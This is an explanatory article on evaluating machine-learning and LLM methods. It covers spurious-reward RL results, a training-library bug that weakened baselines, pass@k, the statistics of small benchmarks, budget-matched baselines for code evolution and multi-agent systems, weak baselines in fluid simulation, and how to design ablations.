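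Memorisation may also play a part. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the strange results to test questions in the Qwen models' training data. Given the first 40% of one MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest word for word and solved it, while a Llama model of similar size did neither. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers of the network, which it describes as switching the model from reasoning to recall. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, and a model that had only learned to format its answers would show the same pattern. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) stays closer to the clipping account, finding that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's output is.

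These explanations are compatible, since a biased algorithm could strengthen both a habit of writing code and a habit of reciting answers. Results on AIME, an American mathematics competition, provide some evidence for memorisation. On the 2024 problems, random rewards raised the 7B model's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards by 15.3. On the 2025 problems, which postdate the model's training data, correct rewards still did clearly better than the weaker rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. However, each year has only 30 problems, so 10 points is about three problems.

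*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined when such effects occur. It tested several surprising claims across different models and kinds of task, including that one training example is enough and that rewards needn't be accurate. Most of these results appeared only when the starting model could already solve the tasks within several attempts. On harder tasks, these methods taught the models little, while ordinary reinforcement learning with correct rewards still worked. This is a better result for RLVR than the random-reward experiments might suggest. It also means that a new method needs to be tested on a model that is bad at the task.

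In February 2026, Shao and colleagues sharpened the conclusion in their abstract, adding that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training with a bad reward as a routine control. For a new reward, this is a more demanding comparison than the starting model, because if a random reward produces most of the same gain, the gain can't be attributed to the new reward.

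### A software bug in the baseline

A baseline can also be too low because the software that trained it was faulty. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found this problem in a series of papers on combining supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates worked solutions, with reinforcement learning (RL). The standard method is to do SFT first and then RL. The papers proposed mixing the two and reported better results than the standard method.

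Training software usually splits a batch of examples into pieces to save memory. It computes a correction to the network from each piece, adds the corrections together and applies the total. With one memory-saving option switched on, the popular library DeepSpeed applied only the correction from the first piece. The fault was easy to miss because nothing crashed and the model still improved. A smaller bug in the OpenRLHF framework averaged the error within each piece and then averaged those averages. If one piece has 100 tokens and another has 900, each token in the shorter piece then counts nine times as much as each token in the longer one.

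With both bugs, SFT alone gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B an average score of 48.3% on six tests. Fixing only the averaging bug raised this to 49.1%, fixing only the DeepSpeed bug raised it to 53.4%, and fixing both raised it to 54.0%. A separate framework with neither bug gave 53.8%, which is good evidence that the fixes were correct. The mixed methods ran in software that didn't use DeepSpeed, so the DeepSpeed bug had lowered only the scores of the SFT baseline they were compared with.

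On a slightly different set of six maths tests, the repaired standard recipe averaged 57.0%, while the best published mixed method, SRFT, averaged 53.2%. Another problem with SRFT's baseline was that its developers had trained the SFT model with a learning rate a tenth as large as the other papers used. Rerunning the baseline with the usual settings raised its score from 48.3% to 53.8% and cut SRFT's lead from 7.6 points to 2.1.

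The correction has weak points. When Limozin and colleagues re-ran one of the mixed methods, LUFFY, they got 46.3%, although its developers had reported 50.1%. A critic could say that they, too, under-measured a competing method, but the repaired recipe beats LUFFY on either figure. On tests of science and general knowledge, SRFT still scored higher, at 62.5% against 59.9%. Mixing the two kinds of training might also help a model that has already had a proper round of SFT, but none of the papers tried this.

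The DeepSpeed bug dates from September 2024. Several groups built on the same software or copied a baseline from a paper that did, so their agreement on the weak baseline score was little evidence that it was right. The bug was discovered only because somebody trained the same baseline in an independent framework and got a different score.

### Letting the starting model try many times

Even a correctly measured starting score doesn't show what the training changed. A model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts will usually fail a test that allows one attempt. If training makes it succeed every time, it may have learned something new, or it may only have become more reliable at something it could already do. Evaluators let the starting model try many times to distinguish between these possibilities.

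The usual measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Drawing exactly $k$ attempts gives a noisy estimate, so evaluators draw a larger number $n$, count the correct ones $c$, and calculate how often a random selection of $k$ would include at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

To estimate pass@k for a problem, the evaluator subtracts from 1 the share of possible selections of k attempts that contain only wrong answers. With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, there are 120 ways to choose three attempts and 56 ways to choose three wrong ones. So pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%, while pass@1 is 20%. The simpler formula 1 − 0.8³ gives 49%, and it underestimates pass@3 on average. The evaluator then averages the estimates over all the problems in the test.

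In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), at different numbers of attempts per problem. The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a test of quantitative science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR, as researchers then practised it, made models better at finding answers they could already produce but didn't enable them to solve new problems. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's solutions raised its score at every number of attempts.

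An obvious objection is that guessing also succeeds with enough attempts. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picks one at random is right 0.1% of the time. With 1,024 attempts, it has a 64% chance of getting a problem right at least once. A model could therefore get a high pass@k on such a test by varying its guesses, and it would beat a trained model that repeats one wrong answer 1,024 times.

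Yue and colleagues checked whether correct answers were lucky guesses by reading the reasoning. They took the hardest problems a model had solved, those where fewer than 5% of its attempts were right. On a school maths test, the base model had at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess would have to pass every test of the code. So guessing probably doesn't explain the result, although the hand-checked samples are small.

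The result may not mean what it seems to mean. On a task with 20 steps, a starting model that gets each step right half the time finishes about one attempt in a million, so pass@k would not detect the ability at any realistic value of $k$. If training raises its success on each step to 99%, it finishes 82% of its attempts. Even if the ability was there before training, nobody could have used it. Pass@k also assumes that there is a way to identify the correct attempt. A programmer can do this with a good set of tests, but a patient given 128 different diagnoses can't tell which one is right.

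A trained model could also score below its base model at high $k$ because its answers have become too similar. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. That helped slightly, but the base model still scored higher. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no consistent loss of variety in four trained models, but they tested only up to 10 attempts. Still, in their results, DeepScaleR's lead over its starting model on AIME 2024 shrank from 9.0 points with one attempt to 0.2 points with 10.

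The finding applies to open models and training recipes from 2025, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would change it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base model can do. Either way, a paper that claims a new ability should report pass@k for the starting model, with $k$ in the hundreds if the budget allows.

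### Telling a gain from noise

Many of these papers use AIME, where one problem is worth 3.3 points. If a model has true accuracy $p$ and the test has $n$ independent questions, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50% accuracy on 30 questions, the standard error is about 9 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 32% to 68%. On the 500 questions of MATH-500, the standard error at the same accuracy is 2.2 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions.

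The task-by-task comparison from the search-tool example also works for two models. Suppose the old model gets 15 of 30 right and the new one gets 18, a gain of 10 points. They are both right on 12 questions and both wrong on 9, which says nothing about which is better. On the other 9, the new model alone is right on 6 and the old model alone on 3. If the models were equally good, each of these 9 would be a coin flip. The *sign test* asks how often 9 flips would come out at least as lopsided as 6 to 3:

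$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{9}{6}+\binom{9}{7}+\binom{9}{8}+\binom{9}{9}}{2^9} = 2 \times \frac{130}{512} \approx 0.51$$

Two equally good models would produce a gap this large, in one direction or the other, about half the time. The same proportions on 300 questions would mean 60 wins against 30 and a p-value of about 0.002. Pairing lowers the standard error of the difference from about 13 points to 10, but it can't make up for having only 30 questions.

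A language model's answers vary between runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 20 seeds each, and scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points. They recommend running tests this small at least ten times and reporting the mean and standard deviation. The same model's AIME score also differed by up to 8 points between computer clusters, so the old and new models should run on the same machines.

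Re-running the starting model greatly shrank some published gains. Several groups had applied reinforcement learning to a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, and one had reported gains of 10 to 15 points for its Open-RS models. In ten runs on AIME 2024, the starting model averaged 28.7% and the three Open-RS models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. The largest of these gains, 2.6 points, is smaller than its standard error of about 2.9 points, estimated from the spread between runs. DeepScaleR, another model trained from the same starting point, averaged 37.0%, a gain of more than three standard errors, and it led the starting model by a similar margin on AIME 2025.

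Hochlehnert and colleagues also confirmed some gains on base models. When they used the same setup to score the model before and after training, three RLVR methods raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4%. These gains are far too large to be noise on 500 questions. But Qwen's own instruction-trained version of the model scored 82.9%, and the RLVR models gained at most 2 points on AIME 2025.

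More runs of the same model don't make up for having few questions. Ten runs on 30 questions give a good estimate of how the model does on those questions, but it might do better or worse on another 30. The evaluator should first average each question's score over the runs, then compare the two models across questions. Treating 300 answers to 30 questions as answers to 300 separate questions would make the standard error much too small.

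Repeated test runs also don't show that the training method would work a second time, because training depends on a seed too. GRPO with random rewards raised the score on one seed and lowered it on another, which more test runs on the better model would not have revealed. Limozin and colleagues repeated both stages of their training three times from different seeds, and the average maths score had a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The 3.8-point lead over the best mixed method is much larger than that, although the mixed method's score was a single number from its developers' paper.

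## Testing a simpler method on the same budget

A new method can beat a correctly measured starting model and still be pointless, because a much simpler method might have done as well for the same money. Many AI systems now wrap a model in software that makes dozens of attempts at a task, criticises them and combines the results. Such a system will usually beat a single attempt by the same model, but so will a few lines of code that ask the model dozens of times and keep the best answer.

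An evaluator can choose a baseline by asking what a competent person would do with the same model and budget if the new method didn't exist. If a program can check the answers, that person would probably generate many and keep the best. Otherwise, they might take a *majority vote*, which means asking the same question several times and using the most common answer. An evaluator who compares the new method only with an older, complicated one learns little, because both could be worse than repeated sampling.

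The evaluator then runs both methods on the same model, with the same task description and hints, and puts about the same effort into tuning each. Copying a competing method's score from an earlier paper usually breaks several of these conditions, because the earlier team probably used an older model and a different prompt. Unequal tuning is harder for a reader to spot, because developers may try thirty settings for their own method and only the default for the competing one, then publish just the two final scores.

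### Money, tokens, attempts and time

*Budget matching* means giving the compared methods the same resources, but the winner can depend on which resource the evaluator holds equal. Suppose two methods search for a program that solves some problem. An "evolver" shows the model its earlier programs before each attempt. Its attempts succeed 10% of the time but must run one after another. A "sampler" sends the same short prompt every time. Its attempts succeed only 4% of the time, but ten can run at once.

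An attempt takes three minutes with either method. The evolver uses 20,000 tokens per attempt and the sampler uses 5,000. The difference in cost is smaller, 6 cents versus 4, because most of the evolver's extra tokens are input, and providers charge less for input than for output. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$.

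| Held equal | Evolver | Sampler | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 attempts | 20 attempts, 88% | 20 attempts, 56% | Evolver |
| $1.20 | 20 attempts, 88% | 30 attempts, 71% | Evolver |
| 400,000 tokens | 20 attempts, 88% | 80 attempts, 96% | Sampler |
| One hour | 20 attempts, 88% | 200 attempts, over 99.9% | Sampler |

The right row depends on what the user is short of. A team with a deadline cares about elapsed time. If testing an attempt means running a costly experiment, the number of attempts matters most. Money is the natural unit for a buyer, although prices change and outsiders rarely know what a company's own runs cost. Price changes don't affect token counts, but these are a fair measure only when both methods use the same model, and even then input and output tokens need to be counted separately.

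### Code evolution against repeated sampling

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) makes this kind of comparison for *code evolution*, a popular family of systems that use a language model to search for a computer program. The system starts from some program, prompts the model to improve it, then runs and scores the result. It puts some earlier programs into the next prompt, choosing them for a mix of high scores and variety, and repeats this hundreds of times. Google DeepMind has used one such system, AlphaEvolve, to improve several mathematical records.

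One of those records is for packing 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The model writes a program that outputs each circle's centre and radius. A checker confirms that no circles overlap or stick out of the square, and the sum of the radii is the score.

Gideoni and colleagues proposed two baselines. In *independent sampling*, the model gets the same prompt up to 2,000 times, and the evaluator keeps the best program. In *sequential conditioned sampling*, the model writes programs in rounds of 20. After the first round, the software adds three earlier programs and their scores to each prompt, choosing at random from those that ran without crashing. After ten rounds, the search starts over with no earlier programs. Neither baseline favours high-scoring programs during the search. Independent sampling has no settings of its own and conditioned sampling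 has three, while a typical code evolution system has dozens.

AlphaEvolve is closed, so the comparison used ShinkaEvolve, an open system of the same type from Sakana AI. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem and used Google's Gemini 2.5 models. The nine problems came from the AlphaEvolve paper.

| Problem | Better is | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Conditioned sampling |
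|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
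| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | Lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems, tied on two and lost on five. Conditioned sampling won on four, tied on two and lost on three. The table is good evidence that ShinkaEvolve's extra machinery helped little at this budget, but it is no evidence that plain sampling is better.

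The comparison was also expensive, and Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem. In a separate test with a similarly bare prompt, only one of three ShinkaEvolve runs found the circle packing that its developers had reported, so a second run could easily have changed some results. But they seem to have tested ShinkaEvolve fairly. It wasn't competitive at its default settings, so they adjusted several of them, and one of its developers helped with the runs.

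The choice of resource mattered less here than in the invented example. Conditioned sampling did well at most budgets up to $20. The baselines took one to three hours per problem, against about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because the baselines' attempts could run in parallel. The baselines looked slightly worse when matched by the number of programs tested, since ShinkaEvolve's programs were a bit cheaper.

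The kissing number is the main reason to doubt that simple methods are enough. It is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch one central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve reached 593, and both baselines stopped at 438. Mathematicians had already found an arrangement of 592, so the $20 baseline searches also fell far short of earlier human work. According to Gideoni and colleagues, language models tend, at least at first, to build an arrangement from scratch rather than extend a known one. AlphaEvolve's lead could come from its search method, a larger budget or more expert guidance, and its budget isn't public.

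Results on other kinds of task were mixed. In ten machine learning competitions with a limit of 24 hours each, conditioned sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system designed for such competitions, on six, and independent sampling did so on two. Both baselines also needed an extra step in which the model debugged its own programs, because almost none ran at the first attempt. On ten hard scheduling and routing-style optimisation problems, where each method could generate 50 programs, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

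### Hints and the statement of the problem

ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for circle packing contains a lot of expert help. It gives the best known score, suggests larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges, and recommends a particular numerical library. With this prompt, ShinkaEvolve found its developers' packing in three runs out of three, compared with one out of three without the hints. But six runs are very few. Even if the hints made no difference, four successes spread at random across the six runs would include all three hinted runs one time in five.

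Still, researchers could easily mistake the effect of such hints for the effect of a search method. They might run their own system with the expert prompt and compare its score with a rival's published score from a prompt with fewer hints.

Giving every method the same hints doesn't fully solve the problem. When Gideoni and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve's expert prompt to their baselines, independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626 and conditioned sampling from 2.636 to 2.621. They suspect that the developers wrote the hints after watching ShinkaEvolve fail, and that the hints therefore correct its typical mistakes rather than those of other methods. Independent sampling did match ShinkaEvolve's packing within 1,000 attempts when given a different aid, a function that calculates the best radii for a given set of centres.

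An evaluator could compare the methods twice, once with a bare prompt for every method and once with hints tailored to each method and written with equal effort. If the ranking changes, the evaluator should specify the prompt as well as the method when reporting which performed better.

How people state the problem can matter even more. For the uncertainty inequality, a problem about functions and their frequencies, mathematicians had a bound of 0.3523, where lower is better. AlphaEvolve reached 0.3521, as did all three methods in the $20 comparison. Gideoni and colleagues then let the programs search a wider family of functions, with eight coefficients instead of four, and rescaled the formulas to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, all three methods reached 0.3482. This improvement is nearly twenty times as large as AlphaEvolve's, and it came from changes people made to the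 problem before the search began.

To credit a search system with a record, someone therefore has to run a simpler search on the same statement of the problem.

### Picking a winner on noisy trials

A search can also mislead its own developers. Suppose it produces 50 agent designs that all have a true accuracy of 50%, and scores each one on 90 independent answers. The scores will scatter by about 5 points around 50%, and the highest will be about 62% on average. A developer who picks the design with that score has chosen it by luck, and reporting the score would overstate the design's accuracy by about 12 points.

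Gideoni and colleagues studied automated searches for harnesses. A model proposed ways of organising up to ten calls to GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to solve AIME problems. The search scored each design three times on the 30 problems from 2024 and kept the best. The winning designs' accuracy fell by more than 10 points on the 2025 problems, whether the search used ShinkaEvolve, the earlier system ADAS or independent sampling.

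Some of the drop may be because the 2025 problems were harder, but plain majority votes, which nobody had selected for their 2024 scores, fell by only about 5 points. The researchers also re-ran the winning designs ten times on the same 2024 problems, and the scores dropped there too, which is hard to explain except by luck in the original selection. On the 2025 problems, all of these designs did worse than a majority vote.

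One evaluation typically costs $1 to $10, so testing every design more thoroughly would be expensive. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that testing all the designs briefly, then retesting only the best fifth with more repetitions, costs about half as much as giving every design the longer test. They also ranked designs by how often one run of a design would beat one run of each of the others. With both changes, independent sampling found a better design, which did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers.

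After better testing, the search matched the simpler method but didn't clearly beat it. The paper recommends using at least 300 answers for final scores. As with prompt selection, the winner's original score shouldn't count towards its final score.

### Several agents or one

Budgets also complicate evaluations of multi-agent systems, where one agent might plan, others do parts of the work, and another combine the results, all running on the same model. These systems usually generate many more tokens than a single agent, so a higher score could come from the extra reasoning rather than the cooperation.

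In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave one agent and five kinds of team the same limit on reasoning tokens for questions that required combining several facts. The teams included agents that took turns on successive steps, agents with different roles, and agents that debated. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% across four models and two sets of questions, and debate, the best team design, averaged 38.8%. At 10,000 tokens the gap had almost closed, at 42.6% against 42.0%. Teams did better at 100 tokens, where debate led by 8 points, but neither kind of system could do much useful reasoning with so few tokens.

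The single agent and the team had the same token limit but didn't use the same number of tokens. In a breakdown for Gemini 2.5 Flash at a limit of 1,000 tokens, the team that worked in successive steps produced about twice as much visible reasoning as the single agent. The single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the team got wrong, while the reverse happened on 72. If anything, the unequal use favoured the team, although the token counts for Gemini are approximate.

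Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical reason to expect this. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything a single agent can see, and $M$ the messages that agents write from it. Rewriting information can't add to what it reveals about the answer:

$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

Here $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The inequality guarantees that an ideal reader of the full context would do at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages. Real models aren't ideal and can lose track of a long or confusing text. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the context's tokens with random ones, the single agent still did better than the team, but at 70% the team did better. A summary by another agent may help when the original is heavily corrupted.

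Results also depend on the kind of task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four team designs on six benchmarks, matching the systems by their maximum number of working steps. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator raised the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%, because different agents could research different sources at once. On planning in the game Minecraft, a team of agents working independently lowered the average score from 56.8% to 17.0%. Many of those tasks took only a few steps in a fixed order, so there was no useful work to divide among the agents.

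Researchers who favour the simple method can also compare it with a weak version of the complex one. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, compared one customer-service agent with a team of three. They counted only the tokens that the agents wrote, because matching total tokens would mostly have penalised the team for reading the same instructions repeatedly. In a pilot, the single agent had read 57 tokens for every one it wrote. The team scored 28 points lower on average, even though its token limit was four times a unit based on the single agent's use.

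But the agent that planned the team's work never saw the descriptions of the available tools, and another agent had to carry out its orders. About three quarters of its orders to change the database weren't executed exactly as written. Yang and Shi disclose this and built a fix, but they didn't rerun the full experiment with it. Their result is a fair assessment of that team, but much weaker evidence about teams in general.

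### Weak rivals in fluid simulation

McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed the literature on using machine learning to solve equations that describe fluids, to find out how common weak baselines are, in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*. A standard solver divides space into a grid and calculates how the fluid changes from one moment to the next. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Researchers train neural networks on the output of these solvers, hoping to get a good enough answer much faster.

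McGreivy and Hakim found 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard solver, and judged that 60 of them (79%) had used a weak one. They applied two rules:

1. Compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time.
2. Compare with an efficient standard method for that equation.

The first rule matters because a standard solver can also be fast at lower accuracy. Without the rule, a solver on a coarse grid could appear hundreds of times faster than the same solver on a fine grid.

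The most cited paper in the review introduced the Fourier neural operator, a network that predicts how a flow develops, and reported a speed-up of up to 1,000 times. On a grid of 256 by 256 cells, the network took 0.005 seconds and the standard solver took 2.2 seconds, but the solver was far more accurate. McGreivy and Hakim used a different standard method that matched the network's accuracy on a grid of only 7 by 7 cells. The network was 7 times faster than this method, but it ran on a graphics processor while the method ran on a laptop's ordinary processor.

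McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten comparisons with stronger standard solvers, and the standard solver did better in seven. In one case, a network that had appeared up to 12 times faster was 35 to 500 times slower than the stronger solver. They didn't select the ten at random, and mostly chose highly cited papers on simple one- and two-dimensional problems, where standard methods may be especially hard to beat.

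The count of 60 also depends on their judgement about which solvers are efficient. They gave papers the benefit of the doubt when unsure, and emailed every paper's authors. They got 15 replies about 23 papers, of which seven agreed with them and six disagreed, and changed several entries as a result. Their search ended in April 2023, so the 79% describes the literature up to then.

Even a fair speed-up leaves out the cost of producing training data and training the network. McGreivy and Hakim recommend reporting how many times someone must use the network before it saves any time. Let $C_{\text{data}}$ and $C_{\text{train}}$ be those two costs, $t_B$ the standard solver's time for one problem at equal accuracy, and $s$ the speed-up. Rearranging their formula gives the break-even number:

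$$N = \frac{C_{\text{data}} + C_{\text{train}}}{t_B\,(1 - 1/s)}$$

Suppose producing the training data takes 1,000 seconds, training takes 2,000 seconds, and the standard solver needs one second per problem. A network that is 10 times faster than the solver breaks even after about 3,330 uses. Making the network another 100 times faster only reduces that to about 3,000, because the time spent on data and training stays the same.

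Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the same way of counting in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*. They calculate that in the main application of the original Fourier neural operator paper, a 440-fold speed-up per use shrinks to about 1.5-fold once all the computing time is included. In their own test on flow through porous material, a network with an error below 1% needed more than 30,000 uses to break even. They also show that the choice of test can decide the result even when the baseline is fair. The Fourier neural operator beat another common network on every task in one benchmark, on 43% of tasks in a second and on 20% in a third.

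*Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* (Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) proposes a common testing framework in response to weak baselines and selective reporting. The review *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026) recommends reporting hardware and numerical tolerances. It attributes weak baselines partly to authors from outside fluid mechanics, who may not know the fastest methods. These proposals don't show whether newer papers use better baselines.

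Stricter accounting doesn't always favour the older method. *Breakeven complexity* (Zhang, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) matched learned and standard solvers by error and counted all the computation each required. The results suggest that learned solvers become more worthwhile as the physics gets harder. A finer grid alone may have the opposite effect. In the porous-flow test by Huang and colleagues, the network's error depended on its training data and not on the grid. A coarse standard solver could therefore still match the network on a finer grid, while the network took more computation to run. With 1,000 training examples, moving from a 64 by 64 grid to 512 by 512 raised the break-even point from about 30,000 uses to 900,000.

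## Removing a component and reading the result

A system can outperform a simpler baseline on the same budget even if some of its components contribute nothing. To find out which components produced the gain, an evaluator has to change them and measure again, and the answer can depend heavily on how they do it.

### Four ways to run an ablation

The designs in this table come from Krishnamachari, who recommends testing combinations whenever several factors might affect one another.

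| Design | What the evaluator runs | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one part | The full system, then the full system without each part in turn | What the system loses without that part, given all the others |
| Add one part at a time | The bare system, then a version with one more part at each step | What each part adds to the parts already there |
| Replace a part | The full system with a plain or random equivalent in the part's place | What this version of the part adds over an ordinary one |
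| Test all combinations | Every possible subset of the parts | How much the parts depend on one another |

Removing parts one at a time from a ten-part system requires 11 versions, including the full system, while testing all combinations requires $2^{10}$, or 1,024. When that is too many to run, an evaluator can test a structured subset of the combinations and still estimate the main effects and some of the dependencies between parts. Each version should run with the same seeds and conditions as the main result, because a part that helps on average may do harm in unusual conditions, and an ablation with one seed in one setting would miss that.

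Krishnamachari considers replacing a part the most rigorous design when the part has a natural simpler counterpart. Deleting a part often removes more than the evaluator meant to test. Suppose a planner picks an agent's next step from a list. Without the planner, the agent takes no steps. If a random choice from the same list replaces the planner, the system still runs, as Newell required, and the agent takes as many steps as before. The drop in score then measures the planner's skill at choosing.

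### When to retrain

An evaluator can remove a finished model's search tool or change its prompt without retraining anything. Removing part of the network itself may require retraining, because the rest of the network was trained with that part in place. If the evaluator deletes a layer after training, the later layers receive inputs unlike any they received in training, and the score may collapse even if a network trained without that layer would have done just as well.

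Removing a part from a finished network shows what that network relies on. Retraining without the part lets the other parts compensate, and shows whether the developers needed it. The claim "component C is the reason" is usually about the developers' choice to include C, so testing it requires retraining without C, with comparable effort at tuning. Retraining is also the only way to ablate components that act only during training, such as a set of training examples or a method of correcting errors.

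Replacing a component with another of equal size doesn't guarantee an equal comparison. Researchers usually measure size in parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, but a network can use the same parameters several times. A four-layer block that runs six times in a row does about six times as much computation as the same block running once, with no extra parameters. If the repeated block scores higher, the improvement may come from its design or from the extra computation. Matching computation therefore matters as much in an ablation as in a comparison between rival methods.

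### Parts that overlap and parts that need each other

One hypothetical agent has a search tool (A) and a file of project notes (B), both of which mostly help it find the right piece of code. Another has a checker that spots wrong answers (A) and permission to make a second attempt (B). The checker is useless if the agent can't try again, and a second attempt is no better than the first if the agent can't tell which one is wrong.

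| Agent | Neither part | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search tool (A) and notes (B) | 40% | 55% | 55% | 58% |
| Checker (A) and second attempt (B) | 40% | 40% | 40% | 60% |

Removing the search tool lowers the score by 3 points, and so does removing the notes, but removing both lowers it by 18. An evaluator who ran only the two single ablations might decide that neither part matters and drop both. Removing either the checker or the second attempt lowers the score by 20 points. Those two losses add up to 40, although the two parts together raised the score by only 20.

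Adding the parts one at a time doesn't help, because the order decides who gets the credit. If the search tool comes first, it adds 15 points and the notes add 3. If the notes come first, the figures swap. In the other agent, whichever part comes last gets all 20 points. The *interaction* measures how far the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects:

$$\text{interaction} = S(A,B) - S(A) - S(B) + S(\text{neither})$$

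The interaction effect is −12 points for the search tool and notes, which partly do the same job, and +20 points for the checker and second attempt, which depend on each other.

The *Shapley share* deals with the ordering problem by averaging over every order. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a group among its members. For a system with $n$ parts, part $i$'s share is

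$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \left[ S(\text{parts before } i \text{, plus } i) - S(\text{parts before } i) \right]$$

Two parts can be added in only two orders. The search tool adds 15 points if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its share is (15 + 3) / 2 = 9, and the notes also get 9. The checker adds 0 or 20 points depending on the order, so it gets 10, and so does the second attempt.

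These shares always add up to the total gain, 18 points for one agent and 20 for the other, so they don't count any points twice. They are also more precise than estimates from removing one part. On 200 tasks, each of the four scores has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the four runs are independent, an estimate from removing one part has a standard error of 5 points, while a Shapley share has a standard error of 3.5 because it uses all four scores. The interaction has a standard error of 7 points, so the evaluator can't rule out chance as the explanation for the −12 without comparing the versions task by task.

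But the shares aren't enough for a developer to decide which parts to keep. Removing the search tool, which has a share of 9, would lower the score by only 3 points, while removing the checker, which has a share of 10, would eliminate the entire gain from the second attempt. The shares also depend on how the evaluator divides the system. Suppose the checker consists of one program that runs tests and another that reads the results, and neither works alone. If the evaluator counts them as two parts, the second attempt's share falls from 10 to 6.7, the same as each of theirs, without any change to the agent. For a system with only two or three parts, publishing the score of every combination is more useful than publishing the shares alone.

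### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) shows how much a few ablations can change the explanation of a result. HRM is a network with only 27 million parameters and no training on ordinary text. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, June 2025) reported that it scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, ahead of OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high at 34.5%. Each ARC-AGI-1 task gives a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some transformation, and the solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

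Wang and colleagues attributed this to a design inspired by the brain, in which regions work at different speeds. HRM contains a slow "high-level" network for planning and a fast "low-level" network for details, which pass information back and forth. But the system had several other parts:

- An outer loop feeds the model's internal state back into it up to 16 times, so that it can revise its answer. During training, it receives a correction after each pass.
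- Software makes up to 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle by rotating, flipping or recolouring it. The model solves the copies, and a majority vote picks the answer.
- The training data include the example pairs from the evaluation tasks, though not the answers that the model has to predict.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) points out that the original HRM paper had no ablation table. Two months after the release, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, published its own tests in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, which gives the original claim as 41%.

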